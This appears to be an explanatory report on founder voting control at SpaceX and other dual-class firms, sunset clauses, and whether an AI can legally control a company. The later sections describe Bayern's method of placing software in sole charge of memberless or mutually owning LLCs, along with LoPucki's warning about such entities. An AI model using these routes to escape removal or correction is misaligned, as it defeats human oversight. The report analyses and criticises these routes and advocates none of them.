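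Suppose Larkspur is a listed company and buys lorries from Vera for twice what they are worth. In Delaware, she might have to show that the price was fair, unless independent directors or the other shareholders had properly approved the deal. In Texas, the shareholders would have to prove something like fraud, not just a bad price.

SpaceX's bylaws require disputes to go first to the Texas Business Court. If another court makes a final decision not to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to arbitration in Houston, where private arbitrators decide it instead of a judge. Claims that only federal courts can hear, including many under securities law, are the most likely to end up in arbitration. Investors give up jury trials and may not sue as a group unless the company agrees. If more than three similar claims reach arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait.

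A court can review an arbitration award for legal error, as it would a trial judgment, but the parties must file their papers under seal as far as the law permits. SpaceX warned investors that a court might refuse to enforce some of these terms. A Delaware statute prevents a charter or bylaw from keeping claims about a company's internal affairs out of Delaware courts altogether.

Shareholders also face limits on putting proposals to a vote. Except when nominating directors, they must have held $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for at least six months. They must also seek the support of holders of at least 67% of the voting power. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so anyone making a proposal has to ask Musk for his vote.

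### What still binds a permanent controller

Fiduciary duties apply even to a founder whom shareholders cannot remove. SpaceX's charter protects directors and officers from damages for many mistakes, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or taking an improper benefit. It also lets directors take business opportunities for themselves or another firm unless they received them solely in their role at SpaceX. This narrows the duty of loyalty, which matters for a founder with several companies.

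Courts can sometimes remove a person without a shareholder vote. The Delaware Court of Chancery can remove a director who has a felony conviction connected with the job or has lost a case for disloyalty. It must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that the company would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. A Texas court can appoint a receiver to run a company whose managers act illegally, oppressively or fraudulently, if other remedies are inadequate.

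Federal securities law also overrides any charter. A court can bar someone who commits securities fraud from serving as a director or officer of a public company. In 2018 the SEC accused Musk of misleading investors with posts about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the claim, paid $20 million and gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years. A SpaceX charter clause could not have stopped a similar order, but Musk could have kept his shares and chosen his replacement.

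Damages have less effect on control. In March 2026 a jury found that two of Musk's statements about his purchase of Twitter violated securities law. He challenged the verdict. The case gave Twitter's former investors no say in who runs his companies.

SpaceX also uses exemptions that its stock exchange, Nasdaq, gives to companies with a controlling shareholder, so it does not need a majority of independent directors or a fully independent pay committee. It must still have an independent audit committee, which reviews the accounts and, under SpaceX's policy, any deals between the company and its insiders.

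### The investors' objections and the company's case

A group of public investment officials objected to the plans before SpaceX published them. Their main complaint was that outside shareholders would bear most of the economic risk while Musk denied them a say (Fortune 2026). In June the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large owners, sent SpaceX a second letter. CII (2026) made separate objections to the ten-vote shares and to Class B shareholders' right to elect most of the board as long as one Class B share remains.

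SpaceX's public investors have only one of the two remedies Chancellor Allen described: they can sell their shares, but they cannot vote the directors out. A fund that tracks a stock index has limited ability to sell, because it generally has to hold the companies in the index.

SpaceX told investors that its takeover defences would encourage bidders to negotiate with the company and might lead to better offers. Voting control also lets a founder continue with a project that loses money for years, because shareholders cannot dismiss the founder after a bad quarter. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, and the company expects to invest for several years before it makes steady profits. Nobody had to buy the shares, and the prospectus stated the voting terms on its first page.

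These are good reasons for giving Musk extra votes while he owns a large part of the company, because he loses more money than anyone else if a project fails. They do not justify letting someone with 3.6% of the shares choose most of the board, because that person would lose very little from a bad decision. They also do not explain why Musk's heirs should inherit the same power, since investors who trusted his judgment could not have assessed that of his heirs. Some other companies deal with both problems by ending the extra votes when the founder dies or owns too little stock.

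## What happens to companies under permanent voting control?

Companies that give their founders extra votes tend to do well at first. In one careful comparison of American companies, investors at the end of the listing year valued them 14% more highly than similar companies with equal votes. That advantage disappeared after seven to nine years, yet fewer than one in five of these companies had given up unequal votes by then. Economists have not settled whether the extra votes cause the decline, because founders who can demand them differ from other founders from the start.

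### Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument

Viacom, the media company behind MTV and Paramount, adopted dual-class stock in 1990, when its controller, Sumner Redstone, was already one of the most powerful people in Hollywood. By 2016 he was 93, and Viacom's former chief executive and a long-serving director alleged in a lawsuit that he could no longer stand, read, write or speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of the equity but had no influence over the fight for control. The two sides settled before a court decided whether Redstone was legally competent, and he kept his votes.

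*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues that even people who like dual-class stock should oppose it when it has no end date. Its first argument is that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it lists, but people age and markets change. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, listed in 2017 with a structure that could keep its founders in control for life. They were 26 and 28, so they might still be choosing its directors fifty years later, even if they were no longer good at running the company.

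A founder's stake tends to shrink over time. Founders sell shares to spread their risk or pay for other projects, and extra votes let them do so without losing control. A bad decision then costs them less because they own less of the company.

The last step explains why founders don't fix the problem themselves. Suppose giving up control would raise the company's value by *G*, and control is worth *B* to the founder in pay, prestige or favourable deals. A founder who owns a fraction *f* of the shares gets only *f* × *G* of the gain but loses all of *B*, and so will agree only if:

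*f* × *G* > *B*, which means *G* > *B* / *f*

For a founder with one eleventh of the shares, the gain must be more than eleven times the value of control. At 3.6%, the stake at which Musk could still choose most of SpaceX's board, the gain must be more than about 28 times the value of control.

Suppose Vera founded a company called Larkspur Freight, which has 1,000 shares. She originally owned 400 of them and has sold all but 91. Her shares carry ten votes each and the others carry one, so she still controls the company. The shares trade at $100 and would rise to $120 if she gave up her extra votes. The company would gain $20,000 in value, but her shares would gain only $1,820. If control is worth $5,000 to her, she will keep it. If she still had her original 400 shares, she would gain $8,000 and would agree to give up the extra votes.

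Some economists think that unequal votes can make it easier to replace a founder. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reviews this work, including a model Ferreira helped develop. In a company with equal votes, a more capable buyer may have to purchase the founder's large block of shares to take over. The founder knows more about what the company is worth and may hold out for too high a price. If control comes with fewer shares, they have fewer shares to negotiate over. This argument applies to companies whose high-vote shares keep their extra votes when sold to an outsider, which SpaceX's do not.

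### Valuations after the seventh year

Jackson (2018), then an SEC commissioner, argued against permanent dual-class stock in a speech at Berkeley, comparing it to royalty. Almost half of the companies that had listed with dual-class stock in the previous 15 years had set no time limit on insiders' voting power, according to IR Impact's *SEC's Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018). Jackson compared the valuations of companies with permanent structures and companies with time limits, known as sunsets. *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019) reports that the two groups began to diverge two years after listing, and that after seven years or more the permanent group traded at a significant discount.

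Jackson's analysis was preliminary, and it does not show that adding a sunset would have made the companies with permanent voting control more valuable. Founders who agreed to a sunset may have run better companies, or faced investors who were also stricter in other ways.

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, used a more careful method. Among American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, they matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class ones that were in the same industry, had similar assets and profits, and listed within two years of them. They measured valuation by Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the listing year, q averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their matches. It stayed higher for the dual-class companies through the sixth year,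 but from the seventh it was lower by about 0.2.

Other results in the study support Bebchuk and Kastiel's account. Only dual-class companies with a founder under 49 in a top position had the early premium. Over eight years, insiders' average share of the equity fell from 44% to 34%, and the gap between their votes and their equity grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount appeared mainly in companies where that gap had widened.

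Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long*, found the same pattern in 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. They counted a company as young for its first twelve years after listing. Young dual-class companies had valuations 9% higher than single-class companies, after adjusting for industry, year and other characteristics. As companies matured, valuations fell by 10% more at dual-class companies than at single-class ones. Profit margins, output per worker and pace of innovation at dual-class companies also declined relative to single-class companies.

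Kim and Michaely also looked at how share prices moved when companies changed their voting structure. When a young company announced that it would create high-vote shares, its stock rose by 3.5% more than the market's movements would predict. At mature companies, the stock fell by about 1.2%. When mature companies announced a return to equal votes, their stock rose by 4.4%, while the same announcement had no significant effect at young companies. Investors therefore seem to value a founder's protection when a company is young and its removal when the company is mature.

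Defences other than voting control also seem to serve companies less well over time. Cremers and colleagues cited research finding that single-class companies with protections such as staggered boards were worth more in the first four years after listing and less afterwards.

### Ritter's returns through 2025

Investors still buy dual-class stock. In *Initial Public Offerings*, a regularly updated set of tables, the University of Florida economist Ritter (2026) counted 37 dual-class companies among the 90 operating companies that listed in the United States in 2025. That is 41%, compared with under 7% in 2000. Among the technology companies, 15 of 31 were dual-class.

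Ritter also measured the three-year returns for investors who bought at the end of the first day of trading. His sample covers 9,253 listings from 1980 to 2024, though returns for the most recent ones cover less than three years.

| Companies | Dual-class return | Single-class return | Dual-class return minus the market's | Single-class return minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.5% | 18.0% | −6.7% | −22.0% |
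| Technology | 42.7% | 19.7% | 13.8% | −15.4% |
| Other | 22.9% | 17.0% | −17.1% | −25.8% |

Dual-class companies did better in both groups, and by a wide margin in technology. The figures don't rule out a later decline, because they stop after three years and the discount that Cremers and colleagues found begins in the seventh year. A good return also doesn't prove that founder control helped the company. Investors who expect a founder to waste some of the company's money can pay less for the shares at the start and still earn a normal return.

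A study of large and medium-sized companies from 2001 to 2017 found something similar over a longer period. Adams and Ferreira reported that holders of low-vote shares in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than investors in single-class companies without a controlling family. The researchers thought the extra return compensated investors for the risk that the family might exploit them, but it could equally mean that the families were good at running companies.

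### Founders who leave the job and keep the votes

Extra votes do not seem to keep chief executives in their jobs longer. Adams and Ferreira followed companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. In the first ten years after listing, the original chief executive could expect to serve 6.24 years at a dual-class company and 6.53 at a single-class one. For founders, the difference was seven weeks. Founders stayed about a year longer than other chief executives under either share structure.

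A 2025 study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman matched 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital with similar single-class ones. Dual-class founders were no safer from their boards, since chief executives resigned or were replaced at a rate of 7% to 8% a year in both groups. But buyers acquired only 16% of the dual-class companies, compared with 32% of the others.

These results weaken the claim that founders use extra votes to remain chief executive. They are much less informative about permanent control, because a founder can hand the job to someone else and keep the votes. In 2016, Redstone was not Viacom's chief executive but could still decide who ran it. The evidence on very long tenures is also limited, since Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 founders who were still chief executive eleven years after a dual-class listing.

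### Do the votes cause the decline?

Companies don't adopt voting structures at random. A founder whose company is in great demand can insist on extra votes and still sell shares at a high price. If the excitement later fades, its valuation will fall whether or not the founder can be removed. Cremers and colleagues acknowledged that most of their results also fit this explanation.

Kim and Michaely tried to rule out selection by matching companies that had similar valuations and sizes when they listed. The dual-class companies still declined more. The result held when they allowed for fixed differences between companies, and when they adjusted for single-class companies leaving the stock market more often. These checks make the simplest selection explanation less likely, but they cannot account for everything a founder knows privately. For example, a founder who expects the company to slow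 down in ten years has a special reason to demand voting control that lasts longer.

The mix of companies has also changed. In a study of companies that listed in the 1990s, dual-class companies traded at lower prices than single-class ones from the start. Many of the dual-class companies were businesses that a parent company had partly sold off, and few were technology companies led by their founders. The high early valuations in later research may therefore be due as much to a different kind of company as to a better method. Companies also differ within a single period. In one study of listings from 1988 to 2017, about half of the companies spun out of a parent and still trading after five years had switched to equal votes, compared with 9% of the others.

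The effect of a founder's votes is also hard to separate from the effect of a small equity stake. Adams and Ferreira reviewed a study of dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 and noted that the only finding to hold up under every method the researchers tried was that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity. On that evidence, the main danger is a controller with little money at risk.

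Belgium's experience is closer to an experiment. Dual-class companies made up half the value of its stock market in 1930. The exchange then tried to shame them by printing asterisks beside their names, one for companies that had unequal votes from the beginning and two for those that added them later. Parliament abolished dual-class structures in 1934. Shares in the two-asterisk companies fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose when the ban came. Shares in the one-asterisk companies barely reacted to the asterisks and slipped slightly on the ban.

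The companies did not choose the timing of either event, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of valuations. It supports the American exchanges' policy of allowing unequal votes at a first listing and restricting them afterwards. But a law affects many companies on the same day, so their share prices do not count as separate tests. Also, companies that added unequal votes later are not the same group as old companies.

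Adams and Ferreira concluded that research on the value of dual-class shares remains inconclusive. That is a fair assessment of whether companies should be allowed to list with them. The evidence against making them permanent is stronger, because studies using several methods support the same conclusion and companies that would benefit from switching to equal votes seldom do so. Only 56 of the 373 dual-class companies in Kim and Michaely's sample that listed between 1994 and 2015 had switched.

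### Four kinds of sunset

A charter can end a founder's extra votes on a set date, when the founder's stake falls below a set level, when the founder dies or leaves, or when the other owners vote to end them. Suppose Vera, the founder of Larkspur, lists the company in 2027 with ten votes on each of her 400 shares. She gradually sells 300 of them, retires as chief executive in 2042 and dies in 2055.

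| Sunset | When her extra votes end | How she could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years after listing | 2034 | Only by changing the charter |
| Her stake falls below 20% | When she sells her 201st share | Keep 200 shares |
| She stops being chief executive | 2042 | Keep the title and let others do the work |
| Her death | 2055 | No way to delay it, but she has 28 years of control first |
| The other owners vote after seven years | 2034, if they vote against her | Persuade them to extend |

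An ownership sunset has little effect if its threshold is too low. A 10% threshold would do almost nothing at Larkspur, because Vera already loses her majority when her stake falls below one eleventh of the shares. A death clause stops heirs from inheriting control, but a founder as young as Snap's might not trigger it for half a century, and a software system would never trigger it.

Most sunsets that companies adopt leave the timing to the founder. Kim and Michaely found that 66.2% of dual-class companies had some kind of sunset, but most of these sunsets took effect only if insiders transferred their shares or let their combined stake fall below a threshold. Only 6.4% had one based on time. Yelp, for example, listed in 2012 with a charter that ended its dual-class structure after seven years.

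Founders have become more important in dual-class listings since then, which probably makes fixed end dates less likely. In a 2022 study of nearly 6,000 listings between 1994 and 2019, Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled companies were much less likely than others to adopt sunsets based on time or ownership. They attribute this to bargaining power, since founders who can raise plenty of private money do not need to offer public investors good terms. SpaceX, which has no sunset, fits that explanation.

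A founder with most of the votes can also delete a sunset if the board proposes the amendment, unless the charter requires a separate vote of the other owners. In Delaware, those owners could still challenge the change as unfair.

### The dispute over fixed dates

In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require a sunset, meaning that a company's dual-class share structure would end within seven years of listing unless minority shareholders voted to extend it for up to seven more. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019) was written by an opponent of the proposal, who told Nasdaq that it would be "extremely unwise".

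Fisch and Solomon took no side on whether dual-class stock is good for companies, but they opposed compulsory end dates. They thought any date chosen at listing would be arbitrary because it could not reflect how the company had developed. Seven to ten years may be far too long if a technology founder's plan is failing, and too short if it is working. They preferred clauses triggered by events likely to make founder control less valuable, such as a large fall in the founder's stake, a transfer of the high-vote shares, or the founder's death, incapacity or departure.

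They also worried about how people would behave as the date approached. A founder about to lose control might, for example, sell the company too early or cut long-term research to raise the share price. They did not trust a vote on extension to solve the problem either, because the institutional investors deciding it might not have good reasons to keep a founder who was still worth keeping.

The first objection is right that an average cannot identify the year in which a particular founder stops being useful. But a founder cannot avoid a fixed date, unlike most events, by holding on to a few more shares or a job title. Kim and Michaely preferred time-based sunsets for this reason. Death is equally hard to avoid, but it may come decades after the founder's judgment has failed, as Redstone's case suggests.

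The concern about behaviour near the deadline is strongest when the extra votes end automatically. If the other owners can vote to extend them, the founder has a reason to run the company well to win that vote. Institutional investors may sometimes make the wrong choice, but they lose money if they drive out a founder who was making them richer. Adams and Ferreira noted that shareholders often seem keen to give long-serving chief executives more power, and gave Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas as an example.

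A compulsory sunset could also lead some founders to keep their companies private, leaving ordinary investors with fewer companies to invest in. That risk is real now that private funding is plentiful. A limit that lets founders keep control for seven years, or for the ten or fifteen that Bebchuk and Kastiel suggested, should deter fewer of them than a ban.

On the present evidence, letting the unaffiliated owners vote on whether founders keep control is better than ending that control automatically. The average discount after seven years includes companies whose founders are still the best people to run them, and the other owners have the most reason to identify those companies. An ownership threshold well above one eleventh would separately end the control of founders who have sold most of their shares.

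A single shareholder vote on Redstone's control of Viacom would not have been enough. In 1997, seven years after the company adopted dual-class stock, investors were probably happy with him and would have let him keep control. Kim and Michaely suggested letting holders of the low-vote shares decide every seven years, which would have given Viacom's investors another chance to end his control in 2004 and again in 2011, when he was in his late eighties.

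## Can an AI legally hold control of a company?

An AI cannot be a director of an American corporation, but it can decide what a corporation does. The simplest way is for human directors to follow its advice, which is lawful as long as they keep using their own judgment. Law professor Shawn Bayern has described how to set up a company that acts on a program's decisions and has no human owners or managers. Several American states have declared that AI is not a legal person, but those laws leave both routes largely open.

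### The natural-person rule

Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires directors to be humans (natural persons). Corporate laws elsewhere in the United States impose the same requirement, according to *Beyond Human Oversight* (Daeenabi, 2025). English law is less strict, as the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one human director.

Delaware's rule bars both software and companies from sitting on a board, so an AI could not get a seat through a company it controlled. But the rule does not restrict who may own shares. If an AI controlled a company that held 501 of the 1,000 shares in Larkspur Freight, the invented haulage firm, the AI could choose all three human directors. As a stockholder, that company could also ask, under section 122(18), for vetoes over the board's decisions.

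The charter may offer a more direct route, because Section 141(a) lets it transfer the board's powers to another "person or persons" without specifying that they must be natural persons. A founder could argue that this includes a company run by software. A judge might well reply that because the legislature required directors to be human, it did not intend to let a charter replace them with a machine. Either way, much depends on whether an AI can control a company.

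### Bayern's four steps

A limited liability company (LLC) protects its owners from the company's debts, as a corporation does, but it doesn't need a board. Its owners, the members, can set most of its internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, used this freedom to put software in charge:

1. A human founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
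2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as the software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines that run the software and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The company is already a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue without the software becoming one. The operating agreement makes the software's decisions the company's. Suppose Vera, Larkspur's founder, did this with a copy of Larkspur's route-planning system. The system could sell route plans to other hauliers, keep the money in the company's bank account and hire a programmer to fix its faults. If Vera later regretted the arrangement, she would have no more say in the company than a stranger.

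The software does not need to be very capable. One of Bayern's examples is a program that brokers online storage. The company would need a lawyer, because it could lose a lawsuit by default if it didn't respond, but the founder could hire one in advance. Regulators and courts would have the same powers over the company as over any other LLC, and the state could still dissolve it, but nobody inside the company could overrule the software.

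### Does a company without members dissolve?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about the legal status of AI, objected to the fourth step. In a passage Bayern quotes, he argued that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also pointed out that the statutes make an LLC's members or managers responsible for running it. He expected courts to reject a company with neither as absurd, even if a statute's wording seemed to allow it.

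Bayern replied that a definition should not override the sections that set out when a company dissolves. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the statute describes when an LLC survives losing its last member. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one.

Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute for states to adopt, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that a founder could set a different period in the operating agreement, because the 90-day rule is not on the act's list of dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while it sells its property and pays its debts. That can take years, and software could be in charge throughout.

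Bayern has the better argument about definitions, but his evidence that legislatures accept memberless companies is weaker. The provisions he cites were largely meant for "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. He acknowledges that these differ from a company that software runs indefinitely. The 90-day rule also suggests that the drafters expected a company to lack members only temporarily. A judge could rely on that history to reject Bayern's reading without calling it absurd.

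Bayern answered the charge of absurdity by imagining a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. Bayern asked how this wronged them, and whether a judge should give the house back to a seller who has already been paid. This is a good reason not to undo past sales, but a judge could let the sale stand and still order the company to close, sell the house and pay its creditors. It would be harder to decide who gets the remaining money, since the company has no owners.

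### Two companies that own each other

Bayern has a second method that avoids the argument about members. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that puts software in charge. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder leaves both. Each company is now the other's only member, and neither has a human member.

Corporate law has long limited voting under this kind of ownership. If a Delaware corporation controls a second company, section 160(c) stops the second company from voting any shares it holds in the corporation. Otherwise, directors could use the corporation's money to buy votes for themselves. Bayern notes that LLC statutes typically contain no such ban. The two companies would not need to vote anyway, because their operating agreements leave every decision to the software.

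A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. In Bayern's most extreme example, the founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to agree before the company can change anything. Eleven refusals would block a change, and the founder could pay twenty members to promise to always vote no.

Four people who supported the project could do much the same thing more simply by all remaining members, requiring unanimous consent for any interference with the software, and promising one another not to interfere or ask a court to dissolve the company. They could regain control if all four changed their minds, which makes this company easier to correct than a pair of companies with no human members. But any one of them could keep the software in charge by refusing consent.

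A court can dissolve an LLC whose members are deadlocked, but judges rarely do. They are especially unlikely to do so when the business is still working as its operating agreement intended, and a profitable company run by software would fit that description.

### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted that Bayern's method works but thought it extremely dangerous. An algorithmic entity is a company with no human controller. Software that controlled one company could use it to form many more. LoPucki expected such entities to do best in crime and terrorism, because they have no body for the police to arrest and the threat of prison does not deter them.

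LoPucki also thought that governments would struggle to stop companies run by software by changing company law. American states compete to sell company charters, which encourages lenient rules. A company can easily move its legal home, and other states generally accept the internal rules of the state where it is registered. If Ohio required every LLC to have a human member, a company run by software could move to a state that did not. Officials would also have trouble finding these companies, because most states let people form companies anonymously.

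Bayern defended his method on similar grounds. He argued that one willing state would be enough, and that operating agreements are private, so a founder could hide the arrangement or name a false member.

This is a strong argument against relying on rules about a company's internal organisation, but a weaker one against rules that apply wherever a company does business. Ohio may have little power over who runs a Virginia LLC, but it could require any company that buys land in Ohio to name a responsible human. Some founders would lie, as they do about money laundering, but the state could prosecute a person who signed a false statement.

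Bayern responded to worries about abuse by arguing that people already misuse ordinary LLCs, and that lawmakers should address the harm itself rather than who the members are. But an ordinary shell company has a person behind it who can order it to stop. If a company has no such person, the state may have to shut down the whole business to end one harmful activity.

### When does following an AI become abdication?

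An AI can gain control of an ordinary corporation without any of these devices. Suppose Larkspur's three directors consult an AI system on every major decision and follow every recommendation for two years. Whether they have broken the law depends on whether they have promised to obey the AI and on how they reach their decisions.

A Delaware board cannot resolve to follow whatever an AI system recommends. Under *Abercrombie v. Davies*, directors cannot sign away their judgment, and section 122(18) relaxed that rule only for contracts with stockholders. The directors must therefore decide on each recommendation separately and be free to reject it.

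Directors may rely heavily on other people's advice. Section 141(e) protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's officers and employees, or on outside experts the company chose with reasonable care. The part about experts refers to a "person", so it may not cover advice that comes straight from software. Directors would be safer with a report from an engineer or banker who had checked the system's work.

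*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows the limits of such reliance. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. They relied mainly on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive and had no written study of what the company was worth. The sale price was well above the market price, but the Delaware Supreme Court still found them grossly negligent because they had not properly informed themselves. Directors who approved a merger because an AI recommended it, without understanding how it arrived at the price, would be in much the same position.

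To judge whether directors are still exercising their own judgment, it helps to ask whether they know what goal the system pursues, check how its past advice turned out, and would recognise a bad recommendation. Directors who could not recognise one are no longer exercising judgment, even if they read every page before voting. How often the board agrees with the system is a poor test, because if the system is nearly always right, directors who overrule it now and then to look independent will harm the company.

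This would be hard to prove in court, because the minutes would show three people discussing a proposal and voting for it. Many Delaware charters also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. Under such a charter, a stockholder seeking damages would have to prove something worse, such as that the directors knew they had stopped doing their job.

Lawmakers can also regulate particular decisions. In September 2026 California banned employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Such a rule applies whatever position the AI formally holds, but it has the same weakness as the law on boards, because a manager may approve every dismissal the system suggests.

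### Proposals for AI directors

Some writers think the law should let AI serve openly on boards. Daeenabi would let companies appoint AI directors alongside human ones, and argues that AI can do some things human directors cannot, that the usual reasons for requiring directors to be natural persons are weak, and that American law normally leaves such choices to the business.

Zhaoyi Li proposes making AI systems independent directors with votes, and Resnick's *The Independence Illusion* summarises and defends the idea. Independent directors are supposed to check management, but they often owe their seats to those managers and move in the same social circles. Resnick's example is the payments company Block, which Jack Dorsey co-founded. Its board agreed to pay $300 million for Tidal, a struggling music service owned by Dorsey's friend Jay-Z. When stockholders sued, the court called the purchase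 "by all accounts, a terrible business decision", but dismissed their claim because friendship alone does not make a director biased in law.

An AI director would have no friends to please or career to protect. Engineers could also test it for bias and correct what they found, which Resnick argues is impossible when the bias comes from a human director's friendships.

But whoever can patch the algorithm can also change how it votes. Managers would normally choose and pay the supplier, so the AI could depend on them even more than a human director does. Li's proposal would work only if someone independent of management chose and maintained the system. The threat of being sued would not discipline an AI, because it has no money of its own to lose.

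Even so, an AI with an official seat could be less dangerous than one that controls human directors informally. Stockholders would know which votes it had cast. If the law treated it like any other director, they could also remove it by majority vote under section 141(k), a power they don't have over an adviser.

### Laws against AI personhood and AI managers

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 declaring that AI is not a legal person, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act under which "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or any type of machine (FastDemocracy, *Statutes and Codification*). Its sponsors were partly reacting to reports of AI chief executives, which they mentioned in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots,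 robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

A law of this kind does not block Bayern's method, because the legal person in that method is the LLC. It might stop a company from formally naming software as an officer where officers must be legal persons, but it would not stop human officers from following the software's recommendations.

An Ohio General Assembly bill, *H. B. No. 469*, would go further by voiding any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager, or to a "similar role", in any legal entity. A judge could decide that an operating agreement that puts software in charge of an LLC gives the software a similar role. If so, Bayern's second step would fail in Ohio.

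The bill would also prevent an AI from owning or controlling property, but an LLC set up by Bayern's method would presumably keep its property. The bill assigns property connected with an AI to the "person" responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Its definition of a person includes companies, and in Bayern's method the LLC itself operates the software. The bill would also require an AI system's owner to maintain "proper oversight" if the system's output could affect people's welfare, property or safety, but it does not specify how much a human board that follows an AI must decide for itself.

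The bill had its first hearing in October 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. By August 2026 it had received three hearings, but the committee had not voted on it. The Alliance for Secure AI supported it, and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends this year.

Missouri came closest to regulating who controls a company in practice. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* would have banned AI from holding company office and from having "final decision-making authority" over matters that need fiduciary judgment, such as corporate governance and major transactions. The ban would have covered a board that formally agreed to obey an AI, but a board that voted on each of the AI's recommendations could have argued that it made the final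 decisions itself.

The Missouri Senate passed a version of the bill on 6 May 2026, and a House committee rejected it six days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*. The committee voted unanimously, the Columbia Missourian reported, after opponents complained that the bill was too broad and badly drafted.

Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 to ban AI personhood, but the bill stalled in the state Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states*, 2026). In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed a ban that would also prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

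The Regulatory Review criticised the personhood laws for having no end date and no procedure for reviewing the science of AI consciousness. It suggested that such a law could expire after ten years unless the legislature renewed it. This criticism is reasonable for a law that declares what an AI can or cannot feel, but much less persuasive against a ban on AI directors and managers. Whether an AI should run a company depends mainly on whether people can hold it to account and remove it, and a conscious AI could be just as hard to remove.

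### The AI on Kazakhstan's board

The best-known AI director is at Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's $96 billion state investment fund. In October 2025, the fund announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that a system named SKAI had become an independent member of its board "with voting rights". SKAI analyses the fund's internal documents and board decisions going back to 2008. It can vote on strategy, finance and governance, according to *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025).

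SKAI has taken part in at least one board meeting, which reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. In August 2026, the *Board of Directors* page on Samruk-Kazyna's website still listed SKAI as a member. The page gives several human members the title "Independent Director", but not SKAI.

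It is unclear whether SKAI's vote has any legal force. The fund calls it a vote, but if Kazakh company law reserves board seats for humans, it is only advice. A decision that passed by one vote, with SKAI in the majority, could then be challenged. The stock exchange KASE's announcement of a new director, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), does not settle the question, because it put the board at "eight people" without explaining whether SKAI was one of them.

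The fund presented SKAI as a way to make its governance more transparent, but Fergana News asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. Fourteen months later, Kazakhstan was preparing to overhaul the fund after a corruption scandal, according to Smolina (2026) in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*.

Even if SKAI's vote counts, SKAI does not control the fund, because the human directors can easily outvote it and the fund's single shareholder elects the board. An AI that Larkspur's directors always obeyed would have far more power over Larkspur than SKAI has over Samruk-Kazyna, without holding any office.

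## Which legal forms allow a manager that nobody can remove?

The owners of a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) can sign an agreement that leaves them no way to remove its manager. Trusts and Danish foundations have no owners to vote out the people in charge, but a court or a public authority can remove those people. A program on a blockchain can be harder to remove than any manager, because its creators can write it so that nobody can change it, even if a judge orders them to.

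### What an LLC agreement can take away

The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* declares a policy of giving "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". Its default rules protect an LLC's members by letting those entitled to more than half of the profits run the company and those entitled to more than two thirds dissolve it.

The members' operating agreement can replace all of this. It can put a manager in charge, and under the Delaware Code that manager leaves office as the agreement provides. The LLC Act has no equivalent of section 141(k), so members have no statutory right to remove the manager if the agreement lacks a removal clause. The agreement can also deny members a vote and require an outsider's approval for any amendment. Under the Code, members can then amend the agreement only with that approval or through a few other routes, such as a merger, and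 a careful drafter would close those routes too.

Unless the agreement forbids it, a manager may also delegate all its powers to someone else, and the delegation is irrevocable if its terms say so. A corporate board that tried this would be open to challenge under *Abercrombie v. Davies*.

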